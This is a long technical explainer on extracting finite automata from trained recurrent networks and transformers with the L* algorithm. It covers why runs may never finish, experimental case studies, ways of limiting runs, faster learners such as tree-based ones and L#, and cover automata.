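| 2 | 3 | 341 | 881 | not regular after 10,000 passes |
| 3 | 5 | 272 | 808 | not regular after 10,000 passes |
| 4 | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | regular after 400 passes, 4 states |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 | already regular |
| 6 | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 | regular after 600 passes, 3 states |
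| 7 | 5 | 264 | 806 | not regular after 10,000 passes |

Five of the seven networks had apparently learned languages that are not regular, and three of them never became regular. The second training set comes from the language of repeated ab's, written with the digits 1 and 0. L* finds a three-state DFA for that language in a few queries, but we can't infer the language of a network trained on the set from that DFA, because the examples are finite and many languages fit them. Blair and Pollack suggest that a language that is simple for an automaton may not be simple for a network.

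The change to a regular language can be abrupt. After 371 passes through the fourth training set, the analysis gave automata of up to 2,564 states. One pass later, the weights had moved a distance of only 0.004, and the analysis stopped after three steps with Tomita's four-state DFA. Blair and Pollack describe their test as strong evidence but not a proof. The test uses only two resolutions, and the growth could still stop on a finer grid, as it did for the fifth network.

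That network, with 21 states on one grid and 7 on the other, illustrates an objection John Kolen raised in the 1990s to extracting automata from networks. He argued that the hidden states form a continuum and the observer chooses how to divide it, so the extracted machine may reflect the division more than the network. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, still treat this reliance on an artificial division as a main criticism of the field. Casey (1996) partly answers the objection in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*. If a network works as a finite automaton even under small disturbances, its states occupy separate regions of the space, and any sufficiently fine division recovers the automaton.

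The objection is weaker against L*, because L* defines its states as classes of words that the network's accept or reject outputs distinguish. But the objection applies again when the teacher partitions the hidden states to answer equivalence queries.

### What noise leaves

The networks that Casey describes withstand small disturbances. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen ask what a network can recognise if random noise shifts its state after every step. They count a language as recognised if, for some fixed ρ > 0, the network accepts every word in it with probability at least 1/2 + ρ and every other word with probability at most 1/2 − ρ. They prove that every such language is regular, however weak the noise, if the state space is bounded and the noise meets a mild continuity condition.

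In the proof, each prefix produces a probability distribution over hidden states. When the network reads the same further letters from two distributions, the distance between them cannot grow. A suffix that distinguishes two prefixes must make their acceptance probabilities differ by at least 2ρ, so prefixes with nearly the same distribution are equivalent. Because the noise smooths the distributions and the space is bounded, they fall into finitely many groups of near neighbours. There are therefore finitely many equivalence classes of prefixes, and the language is regular by the Myhill–Nerode theorem. For example, in the halving counter for parentheses, the values for depths 20 and 21 differ by about half a millionth, and noise of that size makes them indistinguishable.

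Casey had already stated this result for bounded noise and networks that never err, but Maass and Orponen found a mistake in the proof. It relied on the claim that a closed and bounded set can contain only finitely many disjoint pieces with an interior. But the interval from 0 to 1 contains infinitely many, such as those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4 and from 1/7 to 1/6. Maass and Orponen gave the first valid proof. They also showed that every regular language has a network that recognises it without error if the noise never exceeds a small enough limit.

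Gaussian noise is unbounded, so there is always a small chance of a large shift, and a network with such noise cannot recognise most regular languages either. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, prove that it cannot even recognise the language of words that begin with 0. Each noisy step shrinks the difference between any two distributions over the network's states by at least a fixed factor, so the influence of early letters fades. Apart from finitely many short words, whether the network accepts a word can depend only on its last r letters, for some fixed r. The network therefore cannot recognise the language of repeated ab's, because a mistake at the start of a long word would not change its last r letters.

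A trained network on a computer has no such noise. Its rounding errors are the same each time it reads the same word, so these theorems do not guarantee that its language is regular with a DFA of manageable size. They do show that any other behaviour of a bounded network depends on differences too small to survive noise. The theorems do not cover the idealised LSTM counter, because its cell state is unbounded. Noise still eventually makes its count wrong, since independent errors of typical size s add up to about s√n after n letters.

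### Erratic behaviour on long words

L* can also keep producing larger automata because a network that has learned a regular language becomes unreliable on long words. This can happen even if the network counts and stores only what a small DFA could.

Two prefixes that lead to the same state of the target DFA usually leave the network in slightly different hidden states. If these differences shrink as the network processes more input, no suffix separates the prefixes, and L* can merge them. If the differences grow, the network may accept after one prefix and reject after the other when both are followed by the same long suffix. A correct automaton for the network then needs separate states for the two prefixes. Other pairs can separate in the same way after other suffixes, without following any pattern that a small automaton could represent.

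Oliva and Lago-Fernández tested whether training can prevent this. They trained simple recurrent networks with 20 units on nine regular languages, using words of at most 100 letters, and added random noise to each unit's input. Noise changes a unit's output much less near −1 or 1, where tanh is almost flat, than in the middle of its range, so training drove the active units to the two extremes. On Tomita's third language, the hidden states formed eight compact clusters, each with one successor for each letter. By merging equivalent clusters, they obtained the five-state DFA of the target language without imposing their own division on the hidden states.

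They then tested 20 networks per language on 100 words of a million letters each. The networks trained with noise stayed at 100% accuracy. An ordinary LSTM began to fail at around 300,000 letters on Tomita's third language. It failed much earlier on the words that begin with b and end with a, for which it has to remember the first letter throughout. When the experimenters pushed the noise-trained network for Tomita's third language away from its clusters, it returned to them within a few letters. The test stopped at a million letters, but this recovery is a reason to expect the same behaviour on longer words. Casey's robust networks also require this recovery.

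Newer recurrent designs have the same weakness on long inputs. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) studied models such as Mamba-2, which predict text and carry a fixed-size state from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next. Their predictions often deteriorate once a text exceeds the length used in training. In one Mamba-2 model trained on 2,048 tokens, the spread of the state's values had almost doubled by token 8,192. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that long texts produce states that never occurred in training. More training at the same length can make this worse. One model failed on longer texts only after it had been trained on more than 7.5 times the amount of text usually recommended for its size.

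The remedy supports their explanation. They briefly trained the models further on texts of the old length, but started each text from the model's final state on a different text. After 500 such steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens worked on texts of 128,000. Their states were now even larger at almost every position, so size alone had not been the problem. These models predict text and do not accept or reject words, so the result is evidence about drifting states but does not show whether any network's language is regular.

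Networks trained to accept or reject words are also still in use. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025) trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers in this way on a wide range of languages. They found that the two recurrent designs often did better than the transformer.

A model can also be accurate at the training length and fail completely on longer inputs when a finite automaton could solve the task. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tracking five coloured balls as their five owners swapped them. A finite automaton needs 120 states for this, one for each possible arrangement. The models were transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly to the whole input, whereas an LSTM's recurrence runs from letter to letter. After training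 on 2 to 10 swaps, the smallest model made no errors on new examples of that length. It got the whole arrangement right in 90.6% of cases with 11 to 19 swaps and in 4.6% with 20 to 40. A larger version reached 99.4% and 35.1%, but with 40 to 80 swaps even the best models were close to guessing. A teacher that tested such a model only on short series would confirm the 120-state automaton, but a single test with 50 swaps would almost certainly give a counterexample.

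## What has happened when L* was run on such networks?

Weiss and colleagues ran L* on a few hundred trained networks between 2017 and 2022, and it usually finished on those that had learned a small regular language well. It recovered the target DFA in under a second each time from networks trained on Tomita's seven languages. They also trained 180 networks on random regular languages with five-state or ten-state DFAs and limited each run of L* to 30 seconds. The size of the final automaton in these runs depended on how well the network had learned. LSTMs with 50 units and ten-state targets got 91% of their test words right, and L* ended with 68 states on average. With 100 units the figures were 99% and 23 states, and with 500 units they were 100% and 10 states.

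L* can reach a time limit without its hypotheses growing endlessly. In the 2018 experiments by Weiss and colleagues, L* used up its 30 seconds on three GRUs with 500 units, each time with an automaton of only ten states, exactly as many as the target needs. We can learn from an unfinished run only by looking at the whole series of hypotheses.

Growth is orderly if each hypothesis extends the previous one by the same kind of step, so that a reader can predict the next, and disorderly if a reader can find no rule for the new states. This is a judgement by eye, and some runs change from one to the other. The table lists seven runs that reached a limit of 400 seconds.

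| Target language | Network | States in the target's smallest DFA | Outcome | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced parentheses | LSTM | not regular | right up to depth 8 | orderly |
| Balanced parentheses | GRU | not regular | right up to depth 8, then irregular | orderly, then disorderly |
| a^n b^n | LSTM | not regular | right up to n = 20 | orderly |
| Three kinds of brackets | GRU | not regular | 26 states, then 47 in the next round | orderly, then disorderly |
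| E-mail addresses | LSTM | 13 | 134 states | disorderly |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order | LSTM | 7 | 118 states | disorderly |
| Lists without nesting | GRU | 6 | 441 states | disorderly |

### Orderly growth

For balanced parentheses, Weiss and colleagues used an alphabet of 28 symbols: the two parentheses and the letters a to z, which can appear anywhere in a word. They trained a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of 50 units, on about 45,000 words with up to 11 levels of nesting. Both networks classified all their training words correctly. The teacher searched for counterexamples using a finite partition of the hidden states and returned the shortest one it had found.

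The first eight counterexamples were the same for both networks and matched the run worked out by hand above, from `))` up to eight levels of nesting. The letters a to z do not appear in them, because they do not affect the depth. The LSTM's ninth counterexample had nine levels. By then L* held an automaton that was right up to depth 8, for which ten states are enough, and it agreed with the LSTM on 99.98% of the training words. The teacher had needed only 47 seconds in total to find the nine counterexamples. (When it drew random words instead, the search was far slower.)

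The run on a^n b^n was also orderly. The LSTM had been trained only on correct words, to predict the next letter, so it had no accept or reject output. Weiss and colleagues therefore counted a word as accepted if the network gave each of its letters, and then the end of the word, a probability of at least 0.1. A different threshold can give a different language, so what L* learns depends on both the network and the threshold.

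A DFA that accepts exactly the words a^n b^n up to n = 20 has 42 states, so the automaton was still small when time ran out, but building it had become slow. L* took 46, 54 and 63 seconds to build the last three hypotheses, and had spent another 53 seconds on the next one when the run ended. The teacher found each counterexample in under five seconds.

Orderly growth suggests a counter, because a network that keeps one would produce runs like these, but the evidence is weak. Of the two parentheses networks, only the LSTM can count without limit at finite precision, yet the first eight counterexamples do not distinguish it from the GRU. Any network that handles nesting correctly a little beyond depth 8 would produce the same eight, whether it counts or has a separate region of hidden states for each depth. Such a network's language could be regular, with a depth limit that L* has not yet reached.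 We can only conclude that the networks followed the rule on the words L* queried.

Even the LSTM's run on parentheses may not have stayed orderly. L* was still extending its table after the ninth counterexample when time ran out. Weiss and colleagues cite this run as an example of how L* begins to build a very large automaton and becomes extremely slow when a network has generalised badly. L* did not reach its next hypothesis, which would have shown whether they were right.

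### Orderly growth that breaks down

For the GRU trained on parentheses, the automata stopped growing in an orderly way after the ninth counterexample. That counterexample had unbalanced parentheses with the letter v in the middle, but the GRU accepted it. The next automaton only vaguely resembled one for balanced parentheses. The final automaton still agreed with the GRU on 99.98% of the training words, so the change was not visible in the agreement rate.

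Anyone can confirm this error by running the network on the word, but its cause is less certain. Weiss and colleagues think the GRU had overfitted to the most deeply nested training words, meaning it had learned accidental features of those examples. This is plausible, because the word has fewer levels than the 11 in the training set, so the network failed at a depth it had seen. But a few words are not enough to determine which features it had learned.

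Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU on words with three kinds of brackets, in which the letters a, b and c may stand anywhere. They trained it to predict the next letter on 50,000 correct words of up to 100 letters, and set the threshold for acceptance at 0.01. For 23 rounds, every counterexample but one was a new way of nesting one pair of brackets in another, such as `({})` or `{[]}`. The exception was `[}`, which L* had wrongly accepted. After 128 seconds L* proposed its 24th hypothesis, which had 26 states and recognised many of the correct nestings up to depth 3.

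The next counterexample, `[([])]`, was again a correct word with a new nesting. But the 25th hypothesis had 47 states, more than it would need to handle every nesting up to depth 3. An automaton that is right about all those nestings and rejects anything deeper needs 41 states, one for each of the 40 possible sequences of open brackets and one for the sink. Matching this network takes 42, because it wrongly rejects the empty word. Even with 47 states, the hypothesis still rejected `[[()]]`, a correct word with only three levels.

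The extra states came from the GRU's answers while L* was repairing its table. In one state of the new automaton, the letters a, b and c no longer loop back to that state, although they should have no effect. As a result, the automaton accepts `[([a]])`, in which the last two brackets are in the wrong order. Weiss and colleagues ran the GRU on this word and found that the GRU accepts it too. L* took 68 seconds to build this automaton, compared with under 10 for each earlier one. A few rounds later, the teacher returned `(([[])]]`, another unbalanced word that the GRU accepts.

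Some irregularities, however, are mistakes in the automaton rather than behaviour of the network. Weiss and colleagues repeated the run on the same GRU with a different teacher, which tested words generated from the network's own probabilities. Its first counterexample had 57 letters and four levels of nesting, and L* did not propose a second hypothesis within the 400 seconds. When they limited words to ten letters, L* proposed 23 hypotheses, but these were less regular than before. The last one accepts `]]]}`, which the GRU rejects, and one more counterexample would have corrected this mistake. One therefore has to run the network on the words that a strange automaton classifies unexpectedly before attributing the strangeness to the network.

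### Disorderly growth on regular targets

The target languages in the remaining three runs were regular, and L* would have finished with a small automaton if the networks had learned them perfectly. All three networks had classified every word in their training and test sets correctly.

The first network had learned to recognise simple e-mail addresses. An address begins with a letter, continues with letters or digits, and then has an @ sign, more letters or digits, and an ending such as .com or .net. A DFA for this rule needs 13 states. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on 40,000 words, half of them correct addresses, and tested it on 2,000 more. The teacher soon found `25.net`, `5x.nem` and `2hs.net`, which the LSTM accepts although they have no @ sign. After 178 seconds L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training words was close to chance. The teacher refuted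 it within five seconds. L* then worked on its table for more than three and a half minutes and reached the time limit without proposing another automaton.

The second network had to accept words in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, each at least once, with any letters scattered among them. Weiss and colleagues call this language "counting", but it is regular and needs only seven states. L* proposed the correct automaton for this language after 9.5 seconds. The teacher searched for another 85 seconds and then returned `aca11`, which the LSTM accepts although the digits 2 to 5 are missing.

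All 12 later counterexamples had the same form, a few letters followed by 11. The network accepted four of them, such as `blw11` and `drxr11`, and rejected the other eight, such as `dnm11` and `hu11`. L* kept generalising from one such word to others and then having to correct its automaton, which had 118 states when time ran out.

This automaton agreed with the network on all training words and on at least 99.9% of random words at every length tested. The correct seven-state automaton must also agree with the network on all training words, because the network had classified them perfectly. Nearly all of the extra states therefore describe how the network behaves on words that hardly ever occur in such samples.

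The third network, a GRU, had learned to recognise non-nested lists such as `[S,N,T]`, but it also accepts some words with no closing bracket, such as `[0,F`. L* reached 441 states, while the target has six. The agreement rate was again 100% on the training words and on random words of every length tested.

The e-mail automaton was nearly useless, while the other two were almost perfect. The difference may be due to when L* encountered the network's mistakes. In the run on digits, L* had found the whole rule before it encountered the first mistake. In the run on e-mail addresses, `25.net` was among the first counterexamples, so L* had to account for the network's mistakes before it had learned the rule for correct addresses. Weiss and colleagues' explanation is that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small DFA. Both explanations could be true, and neither has been tested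 directly.

Disorderly growth on a regular target shows that the network has not learned the target exactly, because the teacher can produce words that the network gets wrong. The automaton's size also reflects the network's behaviour, since L* separates states only on the basis of the network's answers. Consistent with this, L* built larger automata for networks with lower test scores in the experiments on random languages. L* also did not finish, with a limit of either 50 or 1,000 seconds, on a set of 40 networks that got fewer than 80% of their test words right on average.

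It is much harder to tell whether such a network's language is regular. Some of Blair and Pollack's networks apparently learned non-regular languages even though their targets were regular. But a network's language can also be regular and need a DFA with many thousands of states, and the first few hundred states would look just as disorderly as they would for a non-regular language.

Every counterexample in these runs had at most ten letters, while the training words had up to 34, 43 and 74 letters respectively, so the drift of hidden states on long words does not explain the runs. The networks made their mistakes on short words of unusual form. They may well have been unreliable on long words too, but the runs might not show this because the teacher looks for short counterexamples first.

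### Other recurrent networks, and transformers

*Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yellin and Weiss, 2021) reports the largest set of runs on non-regular targets. Yellin and Weiss trained small LSTMs, with two layers of ten units, on 15 such languages and gave L* up to 1,000 seconds on each. Each run produced between 6 and 30 automata. They compared each automaton with the next and identified the piece that had been added, so one can measure how orderly the sequence is by counting how often the same piece recurs. On a^n b^n, L* proposed 18 automata, and 16 of the 17 steps between them added the same piece.

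Yellin and Weiss report some noise in almost every series, and they had to discard pieces that appeared only once. The first few automata, which reflect only very short words, often had a completely wrong structure. In one run, the target allowed either of two pairs of letters, ef or gh, at the same place. L* added ef in one round and gh in the next, so a single step of the rule took two rounds. This kind of irregularity comes from the way L* learns, not from an error in the network.

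In the same run, L* also added almost 30 states in one round, which Yellin and Weiss attribute to a very long counterexample. On the three-bracket GRU, a counterexample of only six letters set off the jump from 26 to 47 states, and the new automaton contained mistakes that the network shares. Telling these two cases apart requires the counterexample and some of the newly accepted words, not just the number of states.

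Since then, most of this work has moved to transformers, which carry no hidden state from letter to letter. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) approximates the transformer by a machine with continuous states and then uses L* to obtain a DFA. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) queries the transformer itself to learn a Moore machine, an automaton that gives an output in every state. It argues against training a recurrent network as a stand-in for the transformer, because the resulting automaton describes the recurrent network.

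No published work appears to have run L* on a trained state-space model, the family of recurrent networks that includes Mamba-2. The nearest work is *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026), which uses both L* and state-space models to learn the same regular languages and compares how much data they need. In that paper, L* queries the target automaton, not a trained model. It is therefore unknown whether L*'s hypotheses would grow in an orderly way on the newer recurrent networks, and the only direct evidence is from LSTMs and GRUs.

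The most recent related experiment, in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (Da Silva and Yovine, 2026), used a transformer trained on balanced parentheses. It applied a version of L* that represents words as trees and learns an automaton that reads trees. Such an automaton can handle nesting of any depth with finitely many states, so balanced parentheses no longer force it to grow. In the usual form of this method, L* queries the network only on well-formed words and treats all others as rejected. The run on the transformer ended with two states when L* was used this way.

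Da Silva and Yovine next let L* query badly formed words as well. The run still ended, but with 53 states. L* made 12,001 queries about badly formed words, and the transformer accepted the word in 9,535 of them. These counts do not give an error rate, because the learning process determined which words were queried. Still, they show that the run with two states had missed a great deal of wrong behaviour. The 53 states are not an accurate measure of that behaviour either, because part of the growth may come from the way the method encodes badly formed words as trees. The same procedure produced 21 states for an artificial target that accepts every word, which an ordinary DFA can do with one state.

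## How can the run be limited, and what does each limit do?

Because L* may never finish on a trained network, researchers limit the time, the number of states, the number of rounds or the length of the words in membership queries. When a run exceeds its limit, L* usually returns the last hypothesis it proposed. This automaton has all its transitions, but the teacher never accepted it. The limits stop L* at different points in its loop, so the choice of limit affects which automaton the user gets.

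### Limits on states and query length

*Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) proposes Bounded-L*, a version of L* for networks whose language may not be regular. It limits the number of states and the length of queries. Mayr prefers these to a limit on rounds because they usually determine how much work such a learner has to do.

1. L* repairs the table until it is closed and consistent. If a repair requires a membership query longer than the limit, the run ends and L* returns the hypothesis from the previous round.
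2. L* builds a hypothesis from the table, and the teacher compares it with the network on random words.
3. L* counts the states of the hypothesis.
4. If the teacher found no disagreement, L* returns the hypothesis as accepted. If the teacher found one and the hypothesis has more states than the limit, L* returns it as a partial automaton. Otherwise L* adds the counterexample to the table and starts the next round.

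L* checks the number of states only after the teacher tests a hypothesis, so it can accept one that exceeds the limit. When the state limit stops a run, the final automaton has more states than the limit allows, so a limit of 10 leaves at least 11. That automaton also misclassifies a word the teacher has just found, because L* stops without using the word to correct it.

The automaton can exceed the limit by a huge margin. For words whose twentieth letter from the end is an a, a single counterexample can take the hypothesis from 1 state to 1,048,576. A limit of 10 would not prevent this, because L* first has to finish the table. An implementation could avoid the problem by counting the distinct rows during the repairs. (The Rust library rust-lstar also has a setting for the maximum number of states.)

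The limit on query length acts earlier, during the repairs, and the resulting automaton can be wrong about words shorter than the limit. In the run on balanced parentheses with shortest counterexamples, L* must query words of 3k + 1 letters to reach hypothesis k + 1: a counterexample of 2k letters, one more letter to extend it, and a suffix of k letters. Reaching hypothesis 4 takes words of 10 letters and reaching hypothesis 5 takes words of 13, so a limit of 12 ends the run with hypothesis 4, which is right only up to 7 letters.

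Mayr tested the state limit on an LSTM trained on 160,000 words of up to ten letters. The network had learned its target badly, disagreeing with the target DFA on 43% of test words. Mayr ran Bounded-L* on it 20 times with a limit of 10 states and ε and δ both set to 0.05, so that an accepted automaton would very probably disagree with the network on at most 5% of random words. All 20 runs hit the limit. They produced six different automata with 11 to 13 states, although only the random test words varied between runs.

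On fresh test words, all six automata disagreed with the LSTM less than 5% of the time, even though each had failed its last test. A single disagreement fails the test, so automata within the requested error often fail. An automaton with an error of 2% passes a test of 100 words only about 13% of the time. Mayr also computes a bound on the error from the number of disagreements in the last test.

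To test the limit on query length, Mayr used a second LSTM, trained on other examples of the same target. It disagreed with the target DFA on 33% of test words. With a limit of 12 letters, all 20 runs were again cut off. They produced 11 different automata with 4 to 27 states, all with errors above 5%.

Long counterexamples probably account for part of this spread. If the teacher returns a word of 10 letters, its one-letter extensions have 11, and adding any two-letter suffix to them exceeds the limit. Mayr's teacher returned the shortest counterexample in its sample, but the sample was random, so some runs could end much earlier than others. Because the two experiments used different networks, they do not show which limit is better in general.

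Chance can even decide whether a run finishes. Mayr trained another LSTM on the alternating bit protocol, a simple rule for confirming and resending messages, and limited each query to five letters. Some runs hit the limit and returned an automaton with two states, while most of those that reached a four-state automaton finished normally. Results also varied on a well-trained LSTM, which made one mistake in 16,000 test words. Bounded-L* with both limits returned six different automata for it, with 3 to 13 states.

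### Limits on rounds

A limit on rounds stops L* after an equivalence query, and L* returns the hypothesis that the teacher has just refuted. The Ruby library Lernen offers this limit but leaves it off by default. The limit is easy to state and does not depend on the computer's speed, but it does not control the automaton's size or the running time, because rounds can differ enormously.

Two runs with the same limit on rounds can return automata of very different quality, depending on the counterexamples. On balanced parentheses, for example, the third hypothesis can have 4 states or 12. If the teacher uses Mayr's random samples, a low limit also means that the result is tested on few words, because the samples start at 74 words and grow with every equivalence query.

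It helps to watch the number of states in each hypothesis during the run. The Python library AALpy prints this number, so a user can notice a jump like the one from 26 to 47 states on the three-bracket GRU and examine the counterexample that caused it.

### Limits on time

A time limit can interrupt L* at any point, and if L* returns its last hypothesis, all the work done since that hypothesis is lost. The same limit gives an earlier hypothesis on a slower network or computer, so two results are hard to compare without knowing how many rounds each run completed.

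Weiss and colleagues measured how much a longer limit helps. They used the 40 poorly trained networks on which L* had not finished, four for each of ten random target languages with ten letters and ten states. They ran L* on each network separately with five time limits, for 200 runs in all. The table shows the averages for the ten LSTMs with 50 units, which classified 74% of their test words correctly.

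| Time limit | States in the last hypothesis | Counterexamples | Agreement with the network on ten-letter words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 116 | 5.9 | 84% |
| 100 seconds | 178 | 6.8 | 86% |
| 200 seconds | 300 | 7.5 | 86% |
| 500 seconds | 466 | 8.0 | 88% |
| 1,000 seconds | 810 | 9.1 | 89% |

With 20 times as much time, L* built an automaton seven times as large, but it received only about three more counterexamples and gained five percentage points. On the other three groups of networks, it gained three to five points.

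L* spent most of its time on the observation table. An equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but every 1,000-second run included a round in which L* took at least 314 seconds to get from a counterexample to the next hypothesis. If the time limit expires during such a round, L* returns an automaton that may be several minutes old.

Garat, da Silva and Iturbide (2024), in *Analysis, Evaluation and Improvement of Active Regular Inference Algorithms for Neural Sequence Acceptors*, therefore build an automaton from the unfinished table instead. If the table is not closed, some transitions have nowhere to go, and they send these to a rejecting state with no way out. If the table is inconsistent, they ignore the conflict and treat the prefixes with equal rows as one state. Underneath, this is an incomplete automaton, because some transitions are missing and the extra state only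 hides the gaps. They also keep the table, so that a later run can continue from it. (LearnLib (2018), a Java library, also lets users suspend and resume a learner.)

One experiment tested this on a DFA with 50,000 states, stopping L* every five minutes. After the first five minutes, the automaton built from the unfinished table was more than 82% accurate, while ordinary L* needed a second five minutes to reach that level. At ten minutes, the new method was slightly less accurate than ordinary L*, even though its automaton had more states. After 15 minutes it reached 88%, which ordinary L* never did in the experiment.

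They also used the method in the 2023 TAYSIR competition, on 11 trained networks, including recurrent networks and transformers. L* finished on six of them. On four others, they stopped L* every three hours, saved an automaton and continued with the same table. They got their best results on these four after 15 to 21 hours.

| Competition task | Equivalence queries | Membership queries | States | Error on validation words | Error on the competition's test |
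|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11.8 million | 38,400 | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| 9 | 3 | 5.1 million | 33,700 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 3.1 million | 18,300 | 18.2% | 5.2% |
| 11 | 0 | 4.8 million | 16,000 | 24.9% | 2.2% |

On task 11, L* never reached an equivalence query, so the usual rule of returning the last hypothesis would have returned nothing. The two error columns for this task also differ by a factor of 11, so one agreement rate is a poor guide to how the automaton performs on other words. On the remaining network, task 8, the error grew as L* ran longer. Garat and colleagues eventually submitted an automaton that rejects every word, which was still wrong about a third of the time.

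A short run can be enough if the user only wants to find errors. Black-box checking, a method for testing software, checks each hypothesis for forbidden behaviour as soon as the learner proposes it. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) reports that the bugs it found took on average 3.4% of the queries needed to learn the whole system, but warns that a run with a budget may miss bugs. Similarly, the teacher for the e-mail network found `25.net` within a few seconds, long before L* had a useful automaton.

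### Why rounds become so long

The table grows quickly in the run on balanced parentheses. With the 28 letters that Weiss and colleagues used, hypothesis 20 has 21 states, but by then L* has 211 prefixes in S and 20 suffixes in E. The table has one row for the empty word and one for each prefix in S followed by each letter, which makes 1 + 211 × 28 = 5,909 rows and, with 20 columns, 118,180 cells. Different cells often spell the same word, so a program that stores earlier answers runs the network fewer times than this, but it still has to fill and compare all the rows.

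Comparing rows also takes time. Checking consistency by comparing every pair of prefixes in S takes 22,155 comparisons when S has 211 prefixes. Garat and colleagues instead store one prefix for each distinct row and compare each later prefix only with the stored prefix that has the same row, so the number of comparisons grows linearly with the number of prefixes rather than quadratically.

L* adds every prefix of every counterexample, so most of the 211 prefixes are unnecessary, and 21 would be enough to represent the states. The version of L* that finds one useful suffix by binary search keeps only those 21. In the worst case, the number of membership queries the original L* makes is proportional to kmn², where k is the number of letters in the alphabet, m the length of the longest counterexample and n the number of states. Binary search greatly reduces the effect of m. With it, a 57-letter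 counterexample, like the one that stopped L* on the three-bracket GRU, takes about six queries to analyse and adds one prefix instead of up to 57.

Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani replaced the table with a tree. Each leaf holds a prefix that represents one state, and each branching point holds a suffix. To find where a transition leads, the learner starts at the top, adds the suffix there to the word and checks whether the network accepts the result. It takes one branch if the network accepts and the other if it rejects, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf. For the word `((`, it tries the suffixes λ, `)` and `))`, and the third identifies the state for depth 2. It skips the longer suffixes, whereas L* fills in the whole row.

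The next table compares how much work the three learners do if they all propose the same hypotheses for balanced parentheses over a 28-letter alphabet. The last column counts the queries needed to place every transition in the tree, but not the few needed to analyse counterexamples.

| Hypothesis | States | Cells in the original L* table | Cells with one prefix per state | Queries with a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
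| 10 | 11 | 15,690 | 3,090 | 1,829 |
| 20 | 21 | 118,180 | 11,780 | 6,459 |
| 100 | 101 | 14,142,900 | 282,900 | 144,299 |

The original L* table grows roughly with the cube of the number of states here, and the other two grow with the square. With a budget of a million cells or queries, the original L* would reach about hypothesis 41, and the tree learner would get past hypothesis 250.

### What faster learners cannot change

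Fewer membership queries can mean more equivalence queries. L* often finds several new states from one counterexample because it adds all the counterexample's prefixes at once, while a tree learner adds one state at a time. The tree learner can reuse a counterexample as long as the new hypothesis still misclassifies it, but Garat and colleagues found that the tree learner still needed many more equivalence queries.

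They compared L* with the Kearns–Vazirani learner and with Observation Pack, which combines such a tree with binary search. On random DFAs with 1,000 states, L* took about 4 seconds and the other two each took more than 800. In an Observation Pack run on a DFA with 500 states, equivalence queries took 251 of the 252 seconds. They suspect that their own implementation of the equivalence check partly caused this. With a faster check based on random walks, Observation Pack was quicker than L*.

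In the runs by Weiss and colleagues, by contrast, equivalence queries were short and repairs were very long, so a tree learner may well get further. Weiss and colleagues suggest TTT, a tree learner that Malte Isberner, Falk Howar and Bernhard Steffen designed to cope with long counterexamples, which otherwise make a learner's queries longer and longer.

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) proposes a learner called L#, which stores all the words it has asked about, with the answers, in one tree. Two points in this tree are "apart" if the same continuation has given different answers from them, which means that they belong to different states. L# uses a set of points that are all apart from one another as its states. It can tentatively match any other point to a state that the point is not apart from, so it can produce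 a hypothesis at almost any moment. This would be useful with a time limit, because L# does not have to finish a table first.

The number of queries L# needs grows at most in proportion to kn² + n log m, the same as for the best descendants of L*. But this bound, like the one for L*, depends on n, the number of states, which is infinite for a language that is not regular. Automaticity also sets the same minimum size for every learner's automata. A better learner can reach a later hypothesis within the same budget, but with a perfect teacher it still never finishes.

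### Learning only up to a fixed word length

A learner is certain to finish if we ask only for an automaton that correctly classifies all words of at most ℓ letters and may do anything on longer ones. Champarnaud, Guingne and Hansel (2005) study these automata, which are called cover automata. By the definition of automaticity, the smallest cover automaton for a network's language has A(ℓ) states, which is a finite number whether or not the language is regular.

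*Learning cover context-free grammars from structural data* (2014) describes a version of L* by Florentin Ipate that learns a smallest cover automaton in polynomial time. Both kinds of query refer only to words of at most ℓ letters. Some cells of the table have no answer because the prefix and suffix together have more than ℓ letters, so Ipate's learner treats two rows as similar if they agree wherever both have an answer, instead of checking whether they are equal.

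Similarity is not transitive. With ℓ = 4, the only suffix that can be tested on `((((` is λ. The word is not balanced, and neither is `(` or `)`, so its row is similar to both of theirs. But `(` and `)` are not similar to each other, because `()` is balanced and `))` is not. A long word can therefore fit more than one state, and the learner has to choose one. Different choices can give different automata that are all correct on words up to length ℓ.

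The run ends because the states correspond to pairwise dissimilar prefixes, and there can be at most A(ℓ) of these. Bounded-L* also limits the length of queries, but it keeps the original goal and stops when it would have to query a longer word. The next table shows what happens on balanced parentheses with a limit of 20 letters, an alphabet of only the two parentheses, and a teacher that returns shortest counterexamples.

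| Use of the 20-letter limit | How the run ends | States | Right about all words up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded-L* stops when it needs a longer query | cut off | 8 | 13 letters |
| The teacher tests only words within the limit, but L* may query longer ones | accepted | 12 | at least 20 letters |
| The teacher treats all longer words as rejected | accepted | 67 | at least 20 letters |
| Ipate's learner looks for a smallest cover automaton | accepted | 12 | at least 20 letters |

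LearnLib offers the second method, a complete search up to a chosen depth, as one way of answering equivalence queries. With this method the run ends for every network, because there are only finitely many possible counterexamples. But L* may query words much longer than the limit, up to 31 letters in this example, and on an erratic network it may then add states for behaviour beyond the limit.

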